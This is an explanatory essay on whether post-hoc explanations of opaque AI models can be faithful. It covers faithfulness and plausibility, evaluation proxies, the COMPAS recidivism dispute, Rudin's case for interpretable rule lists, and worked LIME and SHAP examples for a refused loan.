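# Whether explanations added after the fact can be faithful to opaque AI models

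## What a post-hoc explanation is and what makes one faithful

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with showing people how AI models arrive at their outputs. Most current models need explaining because programmers do not write the rules by which, for example, a neural network recognises a face or a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) composes a reply. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and those numbers do not explain the outputs in terms people can understand. Much of the work in the field therefore involves explaining models after they have been built, and researchers disagree about whether such explanations can be true to the models.

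An opaque model is one whose computation people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The face recognition that unlocks a phone is opaque because of its complexity. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity also depends on who is looking, since developers may understand a model that the doctors or customers who depend on it cannot.

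A model is interpretable by design if its makers restricted its form so that people can read its own computation as the explanation. For example, a traditional credit scorecard adds points for years in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment, and applicants whose total is above a cutoff get the loan. Anyone with the scorecard can work out the decision by hand.

A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of a model that wasn't built to provide one. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scorecard, the reasons can be read directly from it. But lenders have begun to use more complex models (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation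 Faithfulness*), which require a separate, post-hoc procedure to work out which factors to put in the letter.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but they say no interpretable form of large language models is known. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about text-processing software, warn that someone still has to check the claim that a model is "interpretable by design". Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word contributes to the next step, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

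Post-hoc explanations take several forms. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, fitted to imitate the opaque one, either across all inputs or near a single input. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for computing these scores, which can be displayed as a heat map when the input is an image. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that a loan would have been approved if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an output. It is closely related to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. An account of internal computation describes which components inside the model produced the output,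 and how.

The form of an explanation partly determines what a reader will miss. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates this with a language model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots and "the most populous county in the USA". An attribution to single words might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". An attribution to pairs of phrases might link "the most populous county" in the claim to Los Angeles County in the evidence. Both concern the same verdict, but only the second shows the connection a human checker would look for.

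### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often treated as one quality. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a developer can train a program on explanations that people wrote and have it produce similar text for a model's decisions. The text will probably sound right, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it describes how the model reached those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction.

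They therefore argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Comparing the explanation with reasons that people have marked as correct also fails, because a model can be wrong, or right for strange reasons, and a faithful explanation would then have to look wrong or strange. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes the resulting problem. If the heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the model may rely on grass or the map may misrepresent a sound model, and a viewer cannot tell which.

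An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with the nicer-looking markings and would make fewer mistakes. But because the markings are random, they would give a false account of what the model relied on.

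In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They took the chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, across 50 questions. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

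In one question, the later sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres. The earlier sentence whose deletion changed the text was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the more obvious candidate, which restates the distance. The example also shows a limit of the method. The problem itself gave the distance, so deleting the restatement removed no information. Participants could therefore have been right about what the later sentence was based on and still wrong about what a deletion would do. Even so, they had read every word of the text and could not predict the model's behaviour from it.

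### Fidelity, faithfulness and completeness

Papers often conflate faithfulness with fidelity and completeness. Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. An explanation is complete if a reader could reconstruct the model's whole behaviour from it. These definitions vary between papers. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement with the model's predictions, while *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as agreement with the model's reasoning. Two of the earlier surveys that Dembinsky and colleagues list treat completeness as part of fidelity.

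A hypothetical bank shows why the difference matters. Its model refuses anyone who lives in the north district or has missed three or more payments, and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 past applicants, the 200 who live in the north district happen to be the same 200 who earn less than £20,000. Ten applicants from elsewhere have missed three payments.

| Explanation of the model | Fidelity on the 1,000 applicants | True to the process? | Complete? |
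|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses people who earn less than £20,000 | 99% | No | No |
| It refuses people from the north district | 99% | Yes, as far as it goes | No |
| A list of every possible application with its outcome | 100% | No, it describes no process | Yes |

Counting matching outputs over these applicants cannot separate the first explanation from the second. An intervention, which is a deliberate change made to see how it affects the output, can. If a northern applicant's income is raised to £50,000, the model still refuses them. The bank could meanwhile publish the income rule, with its 99% figure, as a respectable reason when it is really refusing people by address.

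Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The income rule is a counterexample to this assumption. Mismatched predictions are more informative than matching ones. The ten refusals that neither rule predicts prove that something in each rule is false or missing, but they don't show which.

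*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that leaving out steps or secondary factors only makes an explanation less complete, as long as what remains is true of the model. Under the district rule, a northern applicant who is told that the address decided the matter has learned something true, but the same sentence would be false in a letter to one of the ten others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this kind of problem in general, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They think a strictly faithful explanation is unlikely to be found, and propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

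Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly relax completeness to mean covering enough of the model's behaviour for the intended use. The strict sense leads to the objection from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, that a fully faithful explanation would simply be the model.

### Why every test is indirect

Anyone can check an explanation of the invented bank's decisions against the bank's rule, but nobody has the rule for a real opaque model. Engineers may be able to read every number inside a neural network, but those numbers don't describe it in the terms an explanation uses. A person who had such a description could provide it instead of a post-hoc explanation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) concludes that without a ground truth for the model's reasoning, there is no gold standard for judging whether a chain of thought is faithful, and the existing measures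 are proxies. Sun takes the same view of explanations of language models in general.

The proxies check something that ought to hold if the explanation were faithful. One family compares explanations of similar inputs, on the assumption that a model which decides similarly reasons similarly. Another, common for attributions, erases parts of the input. Let *s(x)* be the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer on input *x*, and let *R* be the words that the explanation marks as important. Two standard measures are:

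- comprehensiveness = *s(x)* − *s(x without R)*, where a large drop counts in the explanation's favour;
- sufficiency = *s(x)* − *s(R alone)*, where a small drop does.

Suppose a model gives the review "awful, not brilliant" a 0.9 probability of being negative. One explanation marks "awful" as the important word, and another marks "not". Removing "awful" lowers the probability to 0.8, while removing "not" lowers it to 0.4, so the explanations have comprehensiveness scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Keeping only "awful" gives a probability of 0.8, while keeping only "not" gives 0.5, so their sufficiency scores are 0.1 and 0.4. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate greater faithfulness, so the second explanation is more faithful by comprehensiveness and the first is more faithful by sufficiency.

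Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three accepted measures: these two and one that checks whether attribution scores predict how much the output changes. Other researchers have concluded from such disagreements that some measures are too unreliable for real use, but Shanklin and colleagues think the measures test different things. A marked word can mean that the output depended on it or that it would have been enough by itself. The marking doesn't show which, so the intended meaning has to be chosen according to the explanation's purpose. The argument is convincing for attributions and marked words, the only forms of explanation they consider. It also implies that who chooses the test matters somewhat, since a developer with several defensible measures can report the most flattering one.

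A proxy can also reward the wrong behaviour. A common test for explanations in words inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noticed in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation which repeats the entire input would always pass. They tested Llama 2, an older family of language models. The largest model's explanations left out a decisive insertion in 24% of cases on common-sense questions and 29% on a task about pairs of sentences. The common-sense explanations therefore looked slightly more faithful, but they also tended to be long and to repeat much of the question. The researchers then measured whether explanations mentioned insertions more often when the insertions had a larger effect. The correlation was 0.08 for the common-sense questions and 0.41 for the sentence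 pairs, so by this measure the sentence-pair explanations looked more faithful.

Researchers can occasionally test an explanation against a known answer. They plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the correct label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. This provides a ground truth for one model and one shortcut. Sun cautions that the ground truths in comparable work on chains of thought are tied to the tasks they were built for.

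### What researchers and practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined both the research literature and the habits of people who use the methods. For the literature, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. In 56% of the papers, the authors claimed to test faithfulness, but the language model did not judge whether the tests were any good. Only 11% of the papers contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Only about a quarter of the papers dealt mainly with post-hoc explanation, so the percentages describe the wider field.

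The second survey covered 34 people, most of them academics, who had used post-hoc methods in a project. Eight of them (23.5%) had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct: five assumed they were because they matched expectations, and three were unsure. The most common check, reported by 15 people (44.1%), was a comparison with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this tests plausibility, because it shows whether the explanation matches the factors an expert would have used, and the model may have used others. Twelve people used a quantitative measure. The sample is small and respondents could choose several answers, but although about three quarters seem to have evaluated their explanations, the share with any evidence about the model itself is probably well below that. When asked whether the methods had helped them reach their goals, 26 of the 34 answered "significantly"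 or "moderately", but users of the heat map with the random words could have given the same answer.

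## A recidivism score and the argument that a faithful explanation would be the model itself

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates them from the answers to 137 questions, either given by defendants or taken from criminal records. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that one question asks whether a parent ever went to prison, but none asks about race. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret.

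ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines whether the scores were biased against black defendants. The reporters fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,172 defendants to estimate the probability that COMPAS had rated a person medium or high rather than low. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. The facts were race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior offences, whether the current charge was minor, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

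For a white man aged 25 to 45 who had no priors, faced a serious charge and did not reoffend, the total is −1.526, which converts to a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. Being black adds 0.477 to the total and raises the chance to 25.9%. That is 1.45 times as high, which is why ProPublica said black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants. But the ratio depends on the person. For men under 25 with three priors, the same weights give 64% for white men and 74% for black men, a ratio of 1.16.

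The regression is a surrogate model of COMPAS. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias and lists "misspecified regression models" among ProPublica's errors. Rudin also thinks the regression misdescribed COMPAS, though she has no stake in it and wants courts to stop using secret scores.

### What the regression could not show

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's documentation gives the score for violent reoffending, before its conversion to the 1–10 scale, as a weighted sum:

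score = −*w₁* × age − *w₂* × age at first arrest + *w₃* × history of violence + *w₄* × education and work problems + *w₅* × history of noncompliance

The score for general reoffending has the same form, with some different scales. Only current age and age at first arrest lower the total. Among people of the same age, the lowest score should therefore go to someone whose first arrest was the current one and who has nothing on the other scales to raise the total. If the documentation is right, a plot of these lowest scores against age should form a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that the line bends, with the general score falling by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

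The bend matters because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward data. If a regression handles age badly, its race coefficient can include part of the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table uses age bands instead, but these are also crude. The regression puts a 25-year-old and an otherwise identical 45-year-old in the same band, although the 25-year-old scores about 0.8 higher on the reconstructed curve.

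Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the best method's typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Their reconstruction is itself a post-hoc explanation. They acknowledge that they assumed each factor contributes separately to the score, that they had no data for the 22 questions on education, work and drug use that feed into the general score, and that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. So it remains unknown whether ProPublica was wrong about COMPAS. But they do show that a regression that includes race can predict the scores well whether or not COMPAS relies on race or close stand-ins for it.

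ProPublica's wording was more careful in some places than in others. In its methods article, it wrote that race was "quite predictive of a higher score", which is true of the regression. In its news story for general readers, it described a test that it said "isolated the effect of race", which sounds like a finding about what drives COMPAS. ProPublica also found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues dispute what this means, since a model using only age does as badly on the same measure. But the result only compares scores with later events, so it doesn't depend on a correct account of how COMPAS works.

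### Rudin's argument

In Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the COMPAS dispute is one example in a general case against post-hoc explanation. By an explanation, Rudin means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the opaque model does. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, and people could use it and throw the model away.
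2. Any explanation of a model that really is opaque must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. Users cannot know whether the explanation in front of them is one of the wrong ones.
4. They therefore cannot trust the explanation, and so they cannot trust the model either.

Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, so it would give the wrong output for 1,000 out of 10,000 defendants. Those errors are the easy ones to catch, because anyone can see that something is wrong when the explanation predicts a low score and the defendant has been given a 9.

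In the other 9,000 cases, the explanation may match the model's output without giving the model's reason, as the invented bank's income rule did. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, and an explanation that imitates it using race. The explanation could match most of the model's outputs, but its stated reason for predicting someone's arrest, "because they are black", would be false every time. Ninety per cent agreement therefore means that at least 10% of the explanations are wrong, and possibly all of them. Even an explanation that matched the model on every input, and so could replace it in use, could still compute its outputs differently.

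The argument is weakest where it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model. A court can check how often people with high scores were later arrested, and a bad explanation does not change that record. It does undermine confidence in the reasons for a particular score, which can matter a great deal to the person scored. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had affected his score, because the calculation was secret.

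Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression would be much less open to objection under that name. It would show that, in these records, black defendants received medium or high scores more often than white defendants with the same entries for age band, priors and the other variables, but it wouldn't be taken to explain why.

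But COMPAS is an awkward example for the general argument. Rudin acknowledges that it is opaque because it is secret and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. If Rudin and colleagues had recovered the whole formula, their explanation would have made the secret model redundant, as she predicts, but it would also have been a completely faithful post-hoc explanation. The claim that "explanations must be wrong" can only apply to models too complicated for any readable description to capture in full. That probably includes most large neural networks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that exact and readable explanations of complex models are usually intractable to compute.

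### Three rules instead of 137 questions

Rudin wants courts to replace COMPAS with a model that needs no separate explanation. Her example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
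- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in the Broward data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. At *λ* = 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without trying them, and it can prove that the list it returns is the best of its kind.

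*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced the method, compared it with COMPAS on ProPublica's data. Over ten splits of the data, the rule lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of the people they had not been fitted to. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by nearly two percentage points between splits, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either method is better. Neither accuracy is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been correct for about 55% of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's main comparison.

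The rules are easy to apply and to dispute. A 22-year-old with two priors can see that the second rule applies to him, and that with one prior the prediction would have been "no arrest". A critic can see that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. The rules also require less data, which leaves fewer chances for error. Rudin calculates that if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms, which have over 130 entries each, will contain at least one mistake. With three entries per person, about 3% of forms would contain one.

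Readable rules can still be unfair. In the same comparison, the rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, but with the rule lists people can see what produces the difference.

Rudin believes many other problems have equally accurate simple models. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of arrests, where she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict power-grid failures in New York, the methods she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which exposed errors in the data that they could then correct. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model.

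This is good evidence about spreadsheet data, but it comes largely from one researcher's projects. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Fleisher (2022) notes that many developers think neural networks are significantly more accurate at tasks such as image recognition and translation. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. That is harder to argue for language models.

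Her policy proposals do not depend on the claim being true everywhere. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under that rule, Northpointe would have had to publish something like the 66.5% figure beside its own.

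### True statements that leave things out

One reply to Rudin is that a statement can be incomplete without being false. She points out in her own paper that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is, and that many judges may not know this. Rudin and colleagues found a man charged with kidnapping who had received the lowest possible risk score because he had no prior offences. A judge who knew about this omission could weigh the charge separately, without needing a copy of the model.

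Rudin's conclusion follows for an explanation that claims to reproduce every output. A statement about one factor, such as that the charge is irrelevant, escapes the argument because it doesn't try to predict scores, yet it can be true of every case. But it answers only some questions. Knowing that the charge is irrelevant does not tell a defendant why his score is 8 rather than 3. Rudin also warns that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, and shows heat maps that look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain why a network labeled an image a Siberian husky or a flute.

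A short explanation is easier to get right than a long one, but someone still has to check it against the model. Rudin's sources for the statement about the current charge include Northpointe's documentation, and her own group found that this documentation seems to be wrong about age.

### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher defends even explanations that are partly false. He restates the objection in three premises: the explanation computes something different from the model, it sometimes gives different outputs, and an explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts the first two and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from scientific models with both faults.

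Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its amount *n* and temperature *T* (*R* is a constant). The law rests on the false assumption that gas molecules do not interact, and its predictions fail under some conditions, such as high pressure. It still helps people understand why a sealed gas presses harder on its container when heated. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Fleisher argues that a simple formula fitted around one decision of a neural network can work the same way, by leaving out most of what the network does in order to show which factors made the difference.

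Fleisher doesn't claim that every post-hoc explanation succeeds. He concedes that if a lender tells an applicant that the refusal was due to low income, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". An idealised account may help a developer understand a model and still fail the person who was refused. Fleisher says that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed the same likeness between post-hoc explanations and scientific models, but took it as a reason to doubt that most of the methods provide understanding. They made an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they favour.

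Oh's version of the defence is about scientific research. He proposes a standard called "bounded factivity", under which an explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly. He also argues that the interpretable models Rudin prefers simplify the world imperfectly, just as post-hoc explanations imperfectly simplify a model.

The comparison holds for a scientist who wants to learn about the world, but it doesn't help a defendant. The three-rule list is a very rough account of why people are arrested, but it is an exact account of how the list itself reached a prediction, which is what the defendant is asking about. A surrogate for COMPAS can be wrong both about why people are arrested and about how COMPAS reached its score. Oh limits his defence to models that researchers can examine freely, which excludes COMPAS, and he concedes that post-hoc explanations come with no performance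 guarantees. He has not yet given a way to measure "bounded", so nobody can currently use his standard to judge whether a particular explanation is close enough.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to say which falsehoods are acceptable. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Both models contain falsehoods, but on the theory of idealisation that Sullivan adopts, a good idealisation only distorts things that make no difference to the result. The gas law can ignore interactions between molecules because they hardly affect the pressure when pressure is low and temperature is high. The assumption about roads made a large difference to the nitrogen model's result, shifting blame from motorways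 to farms, and the institute later removed it.

Sullivan turns this into tests for explanations of AI models. Her "map" test requires perfect fidelity, which she recognises is not enough. Her "elimination" test removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant from the model's input and requires the decision to stay the same. Rudin's imaginary explanation would fail the elimination test because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and those are the only features the model uses.

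She expects the leading methods to do badly. The best one in an experiment she cites agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and other researchers have built models to keep LIME and SHAP from revealing the most important feature. She concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all prone to failing as idealisations. She says she knows of no experiment that captures elimination. The sufficiency measure, which keeps only the marked words, comes fairly close.

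Even an explanation that passed both tests could mislead readers who do not know its limits. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but a defendant has no idea where a simplified account of a risk score stops being accurate. Sullivan therefore wants explanations to make clear that they are simplifications, and wants researchers to check that readers have understood this. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues that explanations can deceive even when no one intends it, through a mixture of technical limitations, readers' biases and the priorities of the organisations that provide them.

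None of these replies gives a post-hoc explanation the guarantee that the three-rule list has. The list's explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misrepresent the calculation. Anyone who relies on a post-hoc explanation has to test it, usually by changing the model's inputs and watching the outputs, and can be confident only about inputs similar to those they tried. ProPublica and Rudin's group could not run such tests on COMPAS because they had only records of past scores. There is no good reason to accept the extra uncertainty when a simple model is just as accurate, as it seems to be for predicting arrests. If no such model exists, people have to choose between an explanation that might be wrong and none at all, and Rudin's argument is then a reason to test the explanation but not to refuse it.

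## A refused loan explained with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

The best-known post-hoc methods feed invented inputs into a model and observe its outputs, without needing access to its internals. LIME and SHAP change an applicant's details, record how the score changes, and use those changes to calculate feature attributions. Counterfactual methods search for a change that turns a refusal into an approval. Outsiders can test many models this way, but nobody outside Northpointe could run invented defendants through COMPAS.

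A small example shows what they can reveal. Suppose a bank's model uses two facts, whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has savings. The four possible combinations are equally common, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with neither a job nor savings scores 0, so the bank refuses her. It might be using either of these models:

| Steady job | Savings | Score under model A | Score under model B |
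|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Under model A, the applicant needs both a job and savings. Under model B, either is enough, but if she has both, the output is 0 again. No banker would write a rule like model B, but a training procedure that only rewards correct outputs on past cases can produce odd combinations like this.

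### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explained in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the method fits a simple surrogate model around a single input:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Get the opaque model's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

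If *f* is the opaque model, *x* the applicant and *z* an altered copy, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*)

where *π*(*z*) is the weight of the copy and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and *σ* sets how quickly the weights shrink. For text, their penalty simply capped the number of words in the explanation.

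In the loan example, suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often. It gives the applicant's own details a weight of 1, copies with one change a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both changes a weight of 1/4. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the best-fitting formulas are:

- model A: −1/9 + 1/3 × job + 1/3 × savings
- model B: 1/9 + 1/6 × job + 1/6 × savings

The applicant would conclude from either formula that a job and savings matter equally and that each would help her. Under model A, however, neither helps on its own. Either one alone does help under model B, but the formula gives its highest score, 4/9, to a person with both, whom the model scores 0.

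Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this kind of failure. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they aimed only for faithfulness near the input. They also warned that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly irregular even near the input. They suggested estimating how well the formula fits and telling the user. That would help here, because the formula accounts for only half of the weighted variation in model A's scores and a fifth of the variation in model B's.

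LIME has been more convincing as a way for developers to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup posts were about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. This gave the researchers reason to suspect the classifier, and the training data supported their suspicion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

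LIME's explanation also depends on which altered copies of the application it randomly draws. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, because copies that differ greatly from the original get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A refused applicant normally sees one explanation and can't tell whether another run would have produced a different one.

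### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. One consequence is that the formulas above give the applicant −1/9 or 1/9 instead of her real score of 0. Their alternative, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

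For any set of features *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The SHAP value of feature *i* is then

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *d* is the number of features and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature *i* also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight. If someone revealed the applicant's features one at a time in a random order, it would be the probability that the features in *S* came before *i* and all the others came after.

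With two features, each weight is 1/2. The averages for the refused applicant are:

| Features that keep her values | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Job only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Under model A, revealing first that she has no job lowers the average from 1/4 to 0. If her lack of savings is already known, the average stays at 0. The SHAP value for the job is therefore ½ × (−1/4) + ½ × 0 = −1/8. Under model B, the calculation is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1/4), which is also −1/8. By symmetry, the SHAP value for savings is −1/8 under both models.

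The bank would therefore send her the same explanation under both models, with −1/8 for her lack of a job and −1/8 for her lack of savings. The values correctly add up to −1/4, the difference between her score and the average. But if she responds by getting a job and building up savings, she gets the loan under model A and is still refused under model B. If she only gets a job, the results are reversed.

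Many other models fit too. Suppose a model gives a score of *p* to people with only one of the two advantages and 1 − 2*p* to people with both. For any *p* from 0 to 0.5, the refused applicant's SHAP values are −1/8 and −1/8. The explanation narrows down the possible models, since she now needs only *p* to work out the other three scores in the table. But it doesn't give her *p*, which she needs to decide what to do.

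Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. These are reasonable conditions for dividing up a total, but none requires the scores to predict what happens when an applicant changes something.

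For a model with 20 features, the exact formula requires averages for more than a million sets of features. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, fits a weighted sum to a sample of these sets, much as LIME does, but it weights the sampled sets according to Shapley theory. It usually treats the features as independent, so it combines some of the applicant's details with details from other people. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

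### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, offer a general way to measure what a recipient learns. They start with the set *F* of all functions the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. For example, she might know that it is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) with at most three questions on any path. When she learns her score, she can keep only the functions that give her that score, which form the set *F*-predict. When she also learns the explanation, she can keep only those that would also produce that explanation, which form *F*-explain.

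An explanation that removes at least one function is "non-trivial", but the removed functions might be unimportant curiosities. To count as "informative", it must make the remaining set less complex:

*R*(*F*-explain) < *R*(*F*-predict)

Here *R* is the Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, take *n* random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

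*R*(*F*) = average of [ max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) × Σ *σᵢ* *f*(*xᵢ*) ]

where *σᵢ* is the coin-toss label of input *xᵢ*. If a set contains a function for every pattern of labels, then knowing that the model belongs to it tells a person nothing about how the model treats other applicants. An explanation that leaves the complexity unchanged has not improved her position in this respect.

The definition excludes some explanations that would pass other tests. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that just repeats the model's output. It depends on the model, applies to the right person and contains no falsehood, but the recipient already knew the output.

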